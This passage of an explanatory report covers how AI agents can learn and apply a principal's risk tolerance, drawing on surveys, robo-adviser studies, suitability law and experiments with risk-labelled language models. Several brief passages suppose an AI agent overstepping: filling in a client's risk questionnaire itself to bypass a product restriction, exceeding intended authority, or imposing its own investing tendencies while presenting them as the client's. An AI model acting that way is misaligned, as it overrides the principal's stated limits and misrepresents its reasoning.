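A record of a user's trades may not show which alternatives the user considered. A user who bought one fund may never have looked at the others, and an agent that assumes they compared all of them will infer preferences they never had. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest following up an observed trade with a question, such as how satisfied the user was with it. The answer would also help separate the user's habits from their aims.

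When an agent has no record of its user, it can start from population averages and adjust them for age or sex. This risks stereotyping the user, and the gain in accuracy is small. In the German survey, sex, age and height together accounted for about 12% of the variation in answers to the general risk question. The adjustments are also easy to get wrong. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe tall people and people with highly educated parents as more risk-averse, citing an earlier version of the German study, but Dohmen and colleagues found that both groups were more willing to take risks.

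### How far the methods agree

Strong evidence suggests that these methods don't all measure the same thing, so an agent can't simply use whichever is most convenient. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 a full day of tests in Basel or Berlin. The 39 measures included questions about risk-taking in general and in specific domains, hypothetical scenarios such as white-water rafting, paid lotteries and games, and reports of real habits such as smoking and gambling.

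The average correlation between self-reported willingness to take risks and behaviour in the tasks was 0.06. The correlation between the tasks themselves was hardly higher, at 0.08. When Frey and colleagues ranked the subjects from boldest to most cautious on each task and averaged the ranks, the result was almost the same as random ranking would give. Self-reports correlated more strongly with one another (0.20) and with real habits (0.13).

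A general factor did emerge from the self-reports and habits. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences* reports that, among the 109 people who returned for a second session six months later, scores on this factor had a correlation of 0.85 with their earlier scores. So people do seem to have a stable leaning towards or away from risk, but the lottery tasks are a poor way to measure it.

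Measures of risk tolerance disagree partly because people change their strategy with the task. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk Preference is a Relatively Stable Personality Trait* (2017) reports that subjects chose differently when a task looked like a game than when it presented abstract odds. A companion paper led by Andreas Pedroni called the disagreement the "risk elicitation puzzle". Some of it may also come from confusion. Pension fund members answer inconsistently across measures even when the choices resemble their own pension decisions, and simulated people who answer half the questions at random are about as inconsistent.

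*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most comprehensive evidence on stability over time, combining 358 measures from 579,114 people. It estimates reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, at 0.61 for self-reported willingness and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Among the behavioural tasks, reliability was 0.33 for investment tasks and 0.21 for insurance tasks. Agreement between measures averaged 0.17, and was about 0.1 or less between different types of measure. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.8 as a usual benchmark for consistency over time and 0.5 for agreement between measures of the same thing.

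More testing can reduce random error. By the standard formula for averaging repeated tests, a person would need to do a typical behavioural task on about five separate occasions for the average to be as reliable as one typical self-report. But the extra testing would not make the task and the self-report agree. Bagaïni and colleagues found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Whether two measures were of the same type and concerned the same area of life mattered more. An agent can't find a principal's "true" gamma by running more lotteries, because different lotteries lead to different answers.

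People's risk attitudes also change over time. In the same data, the correlation between people's earlier and later self-reports fell as the time between them grew, and it was highest in middle age. Dana's answers at 25 would be a weak basis for managing her savings at 45.

### Five classes instead of a coefficient

Given these problems, Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend against fitting a precise parameter to a person's choices between hypothetical lotteries. The resulting model could fit the noise in the person's answers and then be wrong in the next situation. They propose asking the general 0-to-10 question and sorting people into five classes, illustrated by how early each class gets to the airport.

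| Answer | Class | Arrival before an international flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default (average aversion) | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

A developer would build one agent profile for each class. Experts would label the possible actions from extremely safe to extremely risky, or the developer would calculate a ranking, for instance from how bad each action's worst 5% of outcomes are. Once in use, the agent could adjust to its user's choices and comments, but only within the same domain. If Dana kept choosing tight connections, it would book more of them but wouldn't take more risk with her investments.

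The reliability figures support the choice of self-report over lotteries, but they also show that coarse classes don't remove the noise. With a reliability of 0.61 and the spread of answers in the German survey, a person's answer varies by about 1.5 points from one occasion to another. Someone whose typical answer is 5, the middle of the default class, would land in a different class about a third of the time. It would usually be an adjacent class, a mistake that is tolerable in airport decisions but could be expensive in decisions about savings.

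Clatterbuck and colleagues advise measuring each domain separately, but they set the boundaries between classes for the general question. The average German answer to the question about money was 2.4, so a developer who applied the same boundaries to that question would class the typical person as unusually cautious. Each domain needs its own boundaries, based on the answers people give to that domain's question.

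The scheme also doesn't produce a number that an agent could use to weigh Dana's $20,000 offer. "Default" indicates roughly where she stands among other people, but someone still has to decide what a default investor would do when offered that gamble. The scheme is still a proposal, and the paper that describes it calls for more research.

### When a finer answer is worth the trouble

How precisely an agent needs to know gamma depends on the decision. Anyone with $50,000 and a gamma below about 240 should take the coin flip that gains $200 or loses $100, so measuring gamma precisely for choices of this size wastes the principal's time. The agent only needs to find out whether the principal is loss-averse and, if so, whether they want it to act on that. The $20,000 offer needs a more precise measurement, because the right answer changes at a gamma of 2.5 and people on both sides of that value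 are common.

This suggests using the coarse method for everything and adding a few adaptive questions for the large decisions the agent is likely to face. The questions should use the principal's real savings and realistic losses, and cluster around the point where the agent's choice would change. Dana's agent doesn't need to distinguish 2.9 from 3.1. Two or three differently worded questions near the $20,000 offer would be more useful to it than a full price list with prizes of a few dollars.

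Language models make such questions easier to ask because they can phrase them in terms of the principal's own plans, explain the odds and follow up on a surprising answer. Suppose Dana refuses the $20,000 offer. The model could ask about the $200 version, and if she refused that too, loss aversion would be a better explanation than a high gamma. It could also ask whether she doubts that the odds are even, or whether she has a large bill coming. The bill would be a matter of risk capacity, and lottery questions wouldn't reveal it. A fixed questionnaire could include all of these questions, but it would have to ask everyone all of them.

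Inferring risk tolerance from ordinary conversation is more doubtful. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent might take a user who often asks about worst cases to be risk-averse, though in 2024 they knew of no research on how risk attitudes show up in natural language. The inference has the same weakness as one from a trading record, and a more fluent model doesn't remove it. A person may ask about worst cases because they are cautious, because they have rent due soon, or because they have already decided to take the risk and want to prepare for it.

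A developer can test a conversational method without settling what risk tolerance is. The model interviews a group of people, then predicts what each person would do in realistic choices they haven't discussed. Some of the choices should involve real money, since people take more risk when a choice is hypothetical. Some months later, the developer repeats the interviews without giving the model access to the first set, and checks whether it reaches similar conclusions. Most importantly, the developer compares the interview's predictions with those from the single question about money, which takes a few seconds. If the interview doesn't predict people's choices better, the agent should just ask the question.

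## What robo-advisers do and how well it works

A robo-adviser is an online service that asks customers a few questions and uses an algorithm to recommend investments or manage them. These services have turned stated risk tolerance into trades for over a decade, and by 2025 they managed more than $2 trillion, according to *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They are the closest precedent for an AI agent that manages Dana's savings.

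### From answers to a portfolio

Most robo-advisers give points for each answer to a questionnaire and use the total to put the customer in a risk band. Each band has a model portfolio, a ready-made mix of stocks and bonds. The service trades to keep the mix constant and occasionally asks the customer to answer the questions again. The Chinese company in Yan and colleagues' study asks 11 questions, sorts customers into five bands and offers three strategies, with target stock holdings ranging from 24% for the most cautious to 47% for the riskiest. Its customers repeat the questionnaire about every two years.

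Suppose Dana joins a service that asks five questions about her willingness to take risks, each worth 1 to 5 points. She scores 15 out of 25, which puts her in the third of five bands. The portfolio for that band is half stocks, so the service buys $25,000 of a broad stock fund and $25,000 of bonds.

To check whether this fits a gamma of 3, we can use the standard formula for a person whose gamma is the same at every level of wealth:

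share in stocks = expected extra return / (gamma × variance)

The extra return is how much more stocks earn on average than a safe investment. The variance is the square of stocks' volatility, which is the typical size of their yearly swings. Suppose the extra return is 5% a year, the volatility is 18% and bonds are perfectly safe. Dana's ideal share is then 0.05 / (3 × 0.0324), or about 51%. We can use the same assumptions to calculate which gamma each band suits, and what guaranteed yearly loss would be as bad for Dana as being in that band.

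| Band | Share in stocks | Gamma it suits | Yearly cost to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7.7 | $240 |
| 2 | 35% | 4.4 | $66 |
| 3 | 50% | 3.1 | Under $1 |
| 4 | 65% | 2.4 | $45 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.9 | $198 |

Five portfolios are enough to serve her almost perfectly, and putting her one band too high or too low would do her little harm. Neighbouring portfolios on a robo-adviser's menu are so similar that a rough measurement of her risk tolerance is enough. Accepting the $20,000 coin flip, by comparison, would be as bad for her as losing $885 immediately.

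The service also has to act on Dana's answers when prices change. If stocks fall 30% and bonds hold their value, she has $17,500 in stocks and $25,000 in bonds. The service then rebalances by selling $3,750 of the bonds and buying stocks with the money, so that each is again half of the total. Rebalancing fits a constant gamma, which calls for the same share in stocks at any level of wealth, but it means buying stocks just after a crash, when Dana may least want to.

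Now suppose she needs $45,000 for a house in 18 months. Her willingness to take risks hasn't changed, but she can afford to lose only $5,000. After a 30% fall in stocks, the band 3 portfolio would leave her with $42,500 and the band 2 portfolio with $44,750. Only the band 1 portfolio, at $47,000, would leave her with enough. A service that scores risk capacity separately and uses the lower of the two bands would put her in band 1.

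A service that averages the two scores would put her in band 2 and leave her $250 short. The error is larger for bolder customers. A customer who planned to buy the same house but scored 5 for willingness and 1 for capacity would average 3 and could end up $2,500 short.

### What the law requires

Suitability is a financial adviser's legal duty to recommend only what fits the client's situation, aims and risk tolerance. For American brokers, the traditional statement of this duty is Rule 2111 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees them. The notes in FINRA's *2111. Suitability* say that brokers cannot disclaim their responsibilities under the rule or recommend an investment without a reasonable basis for believing that the customer can afford it.

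Rule 2111 no longer covers most advice to ordinary customers. Since 2020 it has not applied to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The official text, in eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest "when making a recommendation" about securities. FindLaw's *Regulation Best Interest* lists risk tolerance, age, other investments, time horizon and need for ready cash among the facts that make up a customer's profile.

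US robo-advisers are generally registered investment advisers, which come under a separate law, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In practice, the standards for brokers and advisers require similar care. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the subject tells both to understand the investment and the investor, and to consider reasonable alternatives before concluding that their advice is in the investor's best interest.

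The SEC's staff published guidance for robo-advisers in February 2017. According to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2017), a service should consider whether its questionnaire gathers enough information to support its advice, whether the questions are clear, and whether the service has dealt with inconsistent answers. Many services let customers choose a different portfolio from the one they recommend. COMPLY's *SEC Issues Regulatory Compliance Guidance for Online Robo Advisers* notes that the staff suggested pop-up boxes for such cases. A pop-up could warn Dana that the portfolio she was choosing didn't match her stated aims.

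In the European Union, Article 25(2) of the MiFID II directive requires firms that give advice or manage portfolios to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses), and objectives (including risk tolerance). The recommendation must fit both the client's risk tolerance and their ability to bear losses, so averaging the two is hard to justify. British rules, which derive from the same directive, require much the same information.

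In its 2018 guidelines on applying the directive, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) tells firms to look for contradictions, such as a client having little experience but an aggressive attitude to risk, and to contact the client to resolve any that matter.

### How well the questionnaires work

In 2011 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's regulator, reviewed 11 risk-profiling tools that advisers used. It judged that nine had weaknesses that could lead to flawed results, including poorly worded questions and over-sensitive scoring. It also criticised firms that relied on a tool without understanding its limits or failed to consider how much a customer could afford to lose.

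Tertilt and Scholz examined seven German, three American and three British robo-advisers in the spring of 2016, entering many combinations of answers and recording the recommendations. *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, a digest of the study by Ross (2019), reports that some questions had no effect on the result. Most of the questionnaires also failed a common test of reliability, which checks whether a person's answers to different questions tend to agree. But a questionnaire that covers both willingness and capacity to take risks should do badly on that test, because people who are willing to take risks aren't always rich. The unused questions are a clearer fault, because customers may believe that the service has taken account of facts that it ignored.

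A larger study found the same problem five years later. Scherer and Lehner (2022), in *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*, wrote programs that filled in the questionnaires of 16 German services and collected about 243,000 recommendations. They measured how much of the variation in the recommended share of risky assets each answer explained. Using more than three answers rarely improved the prediction much. Ginmon and Solidvest each asked for eight pieces of information, but one answer about risk completely determined the recommendation.

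At 12 of the 16 services, the most influential question was about attitude to risk, and greater caution always meant fewer risky assets, so in that basic respect the systems work as intended. Experience mattered most at three others and the customer's goal at one. All 16 asked how much the customer wanted to invest, but the answer hardly affected the advice, as a constant gamma implies.

Scherer and Lehner's main criticism is that the services never ask about the rest of a customer's finances. Their example is a young government employee whose future salary is as safe as a government bond and makes up 90% of her wealth. Even if she is very cautious, she could put all her savings into stocks, because stocks would still be only 10% of her wealth. As with Dana's house equity, the right amount of risk depends on what counts as wealth. Scherer and Lehner think the services collect too little information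 to give such advice for commercial reasons, since customers might not understand it and a firm might struggle to defend it in court after a crash.

The same customer can also get very different advice from different companies. For its *Robo advice 2021 Report* (2021), Better Finance, a European investors' association, tested several services with the same invented customers. The recommendations for a young saver ranged from very low risk to high risk, with expected growth of between 1.90% and 11.69% a year. The advice differs partly because the services offer different ranges of portfolios. In Scherer and Lehner's sample, the riskiest portfolio at one service was 63% risky assets, while at several others it was 100%.

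The services may also ask the wrong mix of questions. *An Evaluation of Robo-Advisor Risk Assessment Questionnaires in Selected Asia Pacific Economies* (Lai and Chow, 2023) sorted the questions of 30 services and found more about risk tolerance than about risk capacity. A service that neglects capacity is likely to miss that Dana needs $45,000 for a house.

### The order of the answers

The layout of a questionnaire can change what people invest in. Yan and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 experienced American investors and asked how large a fall in a $100,000 portfolio they could tolerate over a year. When the largest fall, 40%, was at the bottom of the list of answers, 28% of them chose it, compared with 39% when it was at the top.

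They then ran a trial with 7,141 customers of the Chinese robo-adviser. About half saw each question's most cautious answer first, and the rest saw the boldest first. The last digit of a customer's account number determined which version they saw, so the two groups did not otherwise differ systematically. In the first group, 48% landed in the boldest band, compared with 57% in the second.

The order of the answers also affected what customers bought. Among those who bought one of the company's managed strategies, customers who had seen the boldest answers first put an average of 3,280 yuan more into the aggressive one. The average purchase was 27,840 yuan. But seeing the boldest answers first also made customers 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy any managed strategy. Yan and colleagues suggest that some customers bought nothing because their inflated scores matched them with strategies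 they found too risky. They expect a stronger effect in the United States, where robo-advisers usually carry out trades without asking the customer to approve each one.

The trial also shows how easily a customer can get around a risk band. The company rates its products from 1 to 5 and bars customers from buying any rated above their band. Someone in band 4 who tries to buy a product rated 5 gets a reminder. The restriction makes people think again, but they can then retake the questionnaire and buy the product if they give bolder answers. An AI agent with access to the account might fill in the questionnaire itself, so only the principal should be able to change the answers.

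### Human advisers

Human advisers don't seem to tailor portfolios to their clients more closely than robo-advisers do, even though they can ask follow-up questions. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) found that Canadian clients' risk tolerance, wealth, experience, occupation, time horizon and similar characteristics explained only 12% of the variation in the advice they received. Differences between advisers explained considerably more, and an adviser's own portfolio strongly predicted their clients' portfolios.

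This is a warning for anyone who builds an AI agent. A model picks up investing tendencies in training, and it could apply them to every client while describing each portfolio in terms of that client's stated tolerance. To detect this, a developer can give the model a wide range of invented clients, as Scherer and Lehner did with robo-advisers, and measure how much of the variation in its choices comes from differences between the clients. The developer can then give the same clients to a different model and see whether the choices change.

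Robo-advisers pass the first part of this test more easily than people do. On average, customers' answers explained about 82% of the variation in the German services' recommendations. But that figure measures only how consistently a service applies its own rules, so a service that based its recommendations entirely on answers to an irrelevant question would score 100%.

### When to ask again

People's answers drift over the years, so a service has to repeat its questions. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2022) models a service that chooses how often to consult its client. Frequent contact keeps the service's information up to date, but it also picks up the client's short-lived reactions to the market, such as becoming more willing to take risks after prices rise. The best interval depends on how quickly the client's real preferences change and how strongly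 recent returns affect their answers.

Suppose the service questions Dana again just after stocks have fallen 30%, and her nervous answers put her in band 2. Her target for stocks drops to 35% of her remaining $42,500, or $14,875. The service then sells $2,625 of her stocks instead of buying $3,750 more. If her mood recovers within a few months, the service buys back what it sold, perhaps at a higher price.

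People can also learn something true about themselves from a sudden fall. Dana may never have seen her stocks lose a third of their value, and she may find that she can't live with it. An agent could ask about her risk tolerance on a fixed date each year, and treat answers that follow a large market move as provisional until she repeats them a few weeks later. If she loses her job or decides to buy a house, the agent needs to know at once, because those events change her capacity for risk.

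### What an AI agent can borrow

Separating the capacity to take risks from the willingness to take them is useful well beyond investing. A travel agent that knows Dana doesn't mind tight connections should still ask whether she has to be somewhere by a certain time. If she is flying to her sister's wedding, she can't risk missing the connection, and that should override her usual willingness to accept a tight one.

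Wealthfront, an American robo-adviser, explains in *How did you create the questionnaire to determine my risk score?* that customers who accept a lot of risk in one answer and very little in another get a lower score than the weighted average of their answers. This is cautious, but it treats confusion as a dislike of risk. If the lower score moved Dana down one band, it would cost her the equivalent of about $66 a year for as long as she stayed there. ESMA's approach of going back to the client is better when asking takes little effort, as it does for a language model. Using the lower score makes sense while waiting for her reply.

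An agent also needs to record more than a score. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms using AI consider storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used. Dana's agent should keep the exact questions, the order of the options, her answers, and the band or gamma it derived from them. If it later takes a risk she objects to, she can see whether it misjudged her tolerance or measured it correctly and failed to apply it.

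The small menu of products is much harder to transfer to an AI agent. "Half in stocks" describes Dana's risk well only because the robo-adviser's stock fund holds hundreds of companies. An AI agent could follow the same instruction by putting the $25,000 into a few companies that together were twice as volatile as the fund, with the same expected return. The extra volatility would be as bad for Dana as losing about $1,800 a year, which is far more than the cost of any wrong band in the table.

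AI agents seem inclined to choose such portfolios. Colliander (2026), in *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*, describes research, cited by the Wall Street Journal, on AI models building investment strategies. The models tended to pick concentrated portfolios of expensive, much-publicised companies, and the portfolios didn't beat passive indexes.

Whoever sets up a savings agent can restore some of the protection by restricting it to a few diversified funds. For other tasks, nobody has sorted the options, such as flights, hotels or van sellers, into portfolios of known risk, so a general agent has to judge the risk of each one itself. It can read the principal's tolerance correctly but misjudge the option, a mistake that a robo-adviser can't make.

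### Who owes suitability when customers bring their own agent

In 2026 several American brokers began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Public introduced its version on 31 March, Robinhood on 27 May and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on 11 June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood customers can link an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a separate account, where it can buy and sell stocks with or without the customer approving each trade.

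Under its terms, Robinhood treats an AI agent's investment decisions as the customer's own and doesn't guarantee that anything the agent produces is suitable, according to *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell.

The law is unclear on this. Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker makes a recommendation. If Dana's own agent picks a stock and the broker only carries out the order, the broker can argue that it made no recommendation. FINRA bans brokers from disclaiming their suitability duties, but that wouldn't help Dana if the broker had no such duty to begin with. There is no precise test for what counts as a recommendation, and FINRA says it depends on the facts and circumstances.

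The company that built the agent might owe her a duty instead, but the Husch Blackwell lawyers consider it unsettled whether an autonomous system that recommends or places trades gives "investment advice" in the legal sense. If it does, the adviser could be the developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the tool. The lawyers think the SEC may decide case by case, with years of litigation.

On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes a broker's duties under Regulation Best Interest (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They also asked whether agents or their providers must act in the user's best interest. They warned that a model without the proper context may fail to understand an investor's risk tolerance, time horizon or need for cash. They requested answers by 31 July, but the blog elmerdata.ai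 (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, found no public reply by 13 August.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins had already said in a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy, and that the SEC won't dictate which models they use. The first principle covers a broker that offers its own agent. It is much less clear who has "deployed" an agent when one company supplies the account, another supplies the model and Dana connects them.

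FINRA warns in its oversight report that agents may exceed the user's intended authority, lack specialist knowledge or pursue badly designed goals, and that existing rules still apply when firms use AI. In a January post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA executive described how brokers were starting to use agents, but the post creates no new requirements. Both documents are about the firms' own systems, and neither specifies who must check that a customer's agent suits the customer.

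Colliander writes that licensed Swedish services must assess whether an investment suits the client and must handle complaints, but savers who build their own agents have no such protection. In March 2025, the Swedish regulator and ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, warned that public AI tools have no duty to act in a customer's best interest, even when their advice looks tailor-made.

So if Dana connects her own agent to a brokerage account, she should assume that nobody else will check whether its trades suit her. The agent may never ask about the house, and the broker may have no duty to ask. She has to tell the agent both how much risk she is willing to take and how much she can afford to lose, and keep a copy of what she told it.

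## Describing a personality to the agent

The quickest way for Dana to tell her agent how much risk to take is to describe the kind of person it should act as. She or the agent's provider puts a sentence or two in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any task. Researchers have tested three kinds of personality label:

- Broad traits don't mention risk. Most come from the Big Five, psychologists' usual division of personality into openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A typical label describes someone imaginative, curious and sociable.
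- Direct labels name the attitude, such as "risk-averse".
- Statements of attitude and intention give the person's opinion of risk and what they mean to do about it. One describes someone who generally finds risks worthwhile and leans towards the bolder option.

Psychology offers a reason to expect the third kind to work best. In people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, while the correlation between intending to do a particular thing and doing it is about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) found a similar gap in 11 language models. Each model answered questions about itself and then did a task in the same conversation. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about what the model did. Answers about the specific behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 with what it did in three of the four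 tasks, though only 0.22 in the card game that measured risk-taking.

### How a label becomes a choice

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and a mechanism called attention lets each new piece draw on anything earlier in the text. When Dana's agent chooses between two funds, it draws on the label "cautious" and the fund descriptions together, rather than converting the label into a gamma and storing it.

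In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced this process in five open models. The label hardly pushed the model towards either answer until the model read the options. When the researchers cut the attention links from the options and the question back to the label, only about 3% of the label's intended effect remained. The model therefore works out what the label implies again for each choice, and the result can depend on how the options are worded.

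Labels can also affect choices that have nothing to do with risk. When Ren and colleagues changed a user's label from cautious to bold, the models picked a different colour of phone case. Stating that the user had no colour preference didn't prevent this. Depending on the model, the choice still shifted noticeably in 38% to 76% of 477 test situations.

In another test, the models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. Changing the investor from cautious to bold made the models 95 percentage points more likely to choose the volatile fund when its brochure was vivid and the stable fund's was muted. When the researchers swapped the colours, the difference fell to 69.5 points, even though they had told the models that the colours were random and the investor didn't care about them. The colours had a large effect on three of the five models and almost none on the other two. A cautious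 label could make Dana's agent favour a fund partly because its brochure looks sober.

A description can change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) turned descriptions into patterns of internal activity and added them to four small models. Personality descriptions, including some of thrill-seekers, changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never clearly changed how they played two risk-taking games. Instructions about the game often changed both the answers and the play, but about two-thirds of their effect on play disappeared when the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a general push towards larger quantities.

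Larger models do change their choices when they receive labels as ordinary text, as the next experiments show. But Dana can't check a label by asking the agent how cautious it is.

### Eight descriptions in a foraging game

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured how much risk an agent took when given each description. They used one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a game in which an agent looks for food at one of nine places in a row. The first place gives 1 point, the second 4, the third 9 and so on up to 81, but a predator waits at the far end. An attack loses the agent 10 points and becomes more likely with each step towards the predator. The agents knew the rewards but had to learn the chances of attack over 120 rounds.

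The researchers gave each agent one of eight statements of attitude and intention, with 50 agents per statement. None mentioned the game. They then fitted an exponent, theta, to each agent's choices, so that a reward of r points counts as r^theta and the loss counts as 10^theta. An agent with a theta of 1 is risk-neutral. Lower values mean more caution, and at 0 all rewards count the same, so the agent tries only to avoid attack. For rewards alone, 1 minus theta corresponds to gamma, but the fit ignores any other wealth, so the result isn't comparable with Dana's gamma of 3.

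| Description, in short | Average theta |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; intends to take the safe, sure option | 0.00 |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise; leans towards the safer option | 0.00 |
| The highest average payoff is best; weighs gain and loss evenly | 0.33 |
| A fair risk is worth taking if the reward clearly justifies it | 0.57 |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally, with no strong intention | 0.70 |
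| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; leans towards the bolder option | 1.40 |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; leans towards the bolder option | 1.43 |
| Risks for larger rewards are worthwhile; intends to take the bold option | 1.46 |

People who played the same game averaged 0.74, and agents with no description averaged 0.65.

Agents given bolder descriptions mostly took more risk, but the amount was often wrong. All 50 agents given the mild-sounding description "leans towards the safer option" chose the safest place on every round, as did those given the stronger version. They could earn at most 1 point a round, while people averaged 11.4.

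Suppose Dana's savings agent took "leans towards the safer option" just as literally and kept all $50,000 in bonds. Under the assumptions used earlier for the robo-adviser's portfolios, that would be as bad for her as losing about $640 a year.

The third description, which told agents that the highest average payoff was best, practically defines risk neutrality, so it should have produced a theta of 1. Instead, it made agents more cautious than they were with no description, and Okada and colleagues used it as the "averse" personality in their main experiment. In that experiment, agents given this description earned 7.7 points a round, about half the 14.7 earned by agents that leaned towards boldness.

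It isn't clear why. The agents may have misread the description, or they may have been unable to work out which place paid best on average. An agent that can't do that calculation will fail to follow even a correct description. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller model recalled the rules of another game correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

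None of the eight descriptions produced a theta between 0.70 and 1.40, where many of the human players probably fell. The three boldest descriptions produced nearly identical thetas close to 1.5, the highest value the fit allowed.

Okada and colleagues also compared the three kinds of label in a pilot with five descriptions of each kind and ten agents per description. All three kinds put the agents in roughly the right order. Average thetas ranged from 0.00 to 1.34 for statements of attitude and intention and from 0.00 to 1.35 for direct labels, so stating an intention had no clear advantage over naming the attitude in this test. Big Five descriptions covered only 0.07 to 0.92, and none produced agents that were risk-neutral on average.

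### Why broad traits are hard to control

Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, found similar limits in GPT-4o. They described a series of gambles, asked the model what sure sum it would accept in place of each, and fitted prospect theory to the answers. With no assigned personality, the model was close to risk-neutral. They then gave it personalities that were high or low in one Big Five trait at a time.

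Openness had the strongest link with risk-taking. Its correlation with the exponent that the model applied to gains was 0.63, compared with 0.28 for extraversion. The other three traits, including agreeableness, had no significant correlation with the exponent, and no personality made the model risk-seeking for gains. But the correlation between agreeableness and loss aversion was −0.68, so more agreeable personalities were less loss-averse.

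In GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, more openness instead meant less risk-taking with gains. A provider that switched between these models could reverse a label's effect without changing its wording. Broad traits also predict a person's own behaviour only weakly, so Dana's openness or conscientiousness would be a poor guide to her risk tolerance.

### The same label in newer models

Pham and colleagues tested direct risk labels on more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The label had six levels, from very cautious to very bold. The agents played companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company could move slowly and safely, or move faster and earn more. The leader at the end won a large prize, but each fast move raised the chance that the winner would lose everything.

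| Model | Rise in risky moves from lowest to highest label, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.3 |

The models' risk-taking again followed the order of the labels almost perfectly. In five of the seven models, each bolder label led to more risky moves, and the exceptions in the other two were dips of less than a point. But the same label could affect models very differently. Given a middle label such as "moderate", GPT-5.4-nano made risky moves 96% of the time when it was leading in races with three to five companies, almost as often as with the boldest labels. GPT-5-nano did so 41% of the time in the same situation.

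The labels also affected the agents' behavior much more than real risk attitudes affect people's. Before 341 people played the two-player version, researchers measured their risk tolerance with a paid choice between gambles. Its correlation with their share of risky moves was −0.015, and every group from the most cautious to the boldest averaged between 49% and 62% risky moves. People responded more to what their opponent had just done. An agent with a bold label may therefore behave more boldly than the people it is meant to represent.

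Giving an agent a risk label doesn't always change what it does. In *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, agents managed stock for a business. Those labelled risk-averse tended to hold as much stock as possible, but agents with no label, a risk-neutral label or a risk-seeking label didn't differ significantly in how they pursued profit. The label "risk-averse" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which loss to avoid. Holding a lot of stock protects a business from running out, but for a fishmonger it would be the riskier choice, because unsold fish spoils.

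Labels can also distort decisions in which risk tolerance should play no part. In one kind of sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If you know what the item is worth to you, your best bid is exactly that amount, whatever your attitude to risk. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that a risk-averse label made agents underbid more, while a risk-seeking label made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid far too much. If Dana wanted her agent to bid for a van in such an auction, she would do better to tell it what the van was worth to her and leave out the label.

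Words such as "slightly" or "strongly" don't reliably control how much a description changes an agent's risk tolerance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses a seven-step scale that runs from an "absolute and unconditional" preference for certainty to an equally strong preference for risk, with milder preferences in between. But the foraging results show that a mild description can have the same effect as a strong one. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) also finds that slight changes in wording can produce large, unpredictable changes in how agents choose between lotteries. Adjusting the model's internal activity gave smoother control, but ordinary users of commercial models don't have the access this requires.

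### What models infer from age, sex and wealth

An agent often has facts about its principal for other tasks, such as a date of birth for booking flights. The agent may treat these facts as evidence of the principal's risk tolerance, even if nobody intended them that way.

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models descriptions of 400 invented people, half of them women, and asked about each person's attitude to investment risk. Llama3-8B classed 94.5% of the women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men. For OLMo-2-7B, the figures were 90% and 16%. Sex explained little of how people answered the German survey, so the models greatly exaggerated a modest average difference. A third model wrote the descriptions and could have given men and women different jobs and hobbies, which may explain part of the gap.

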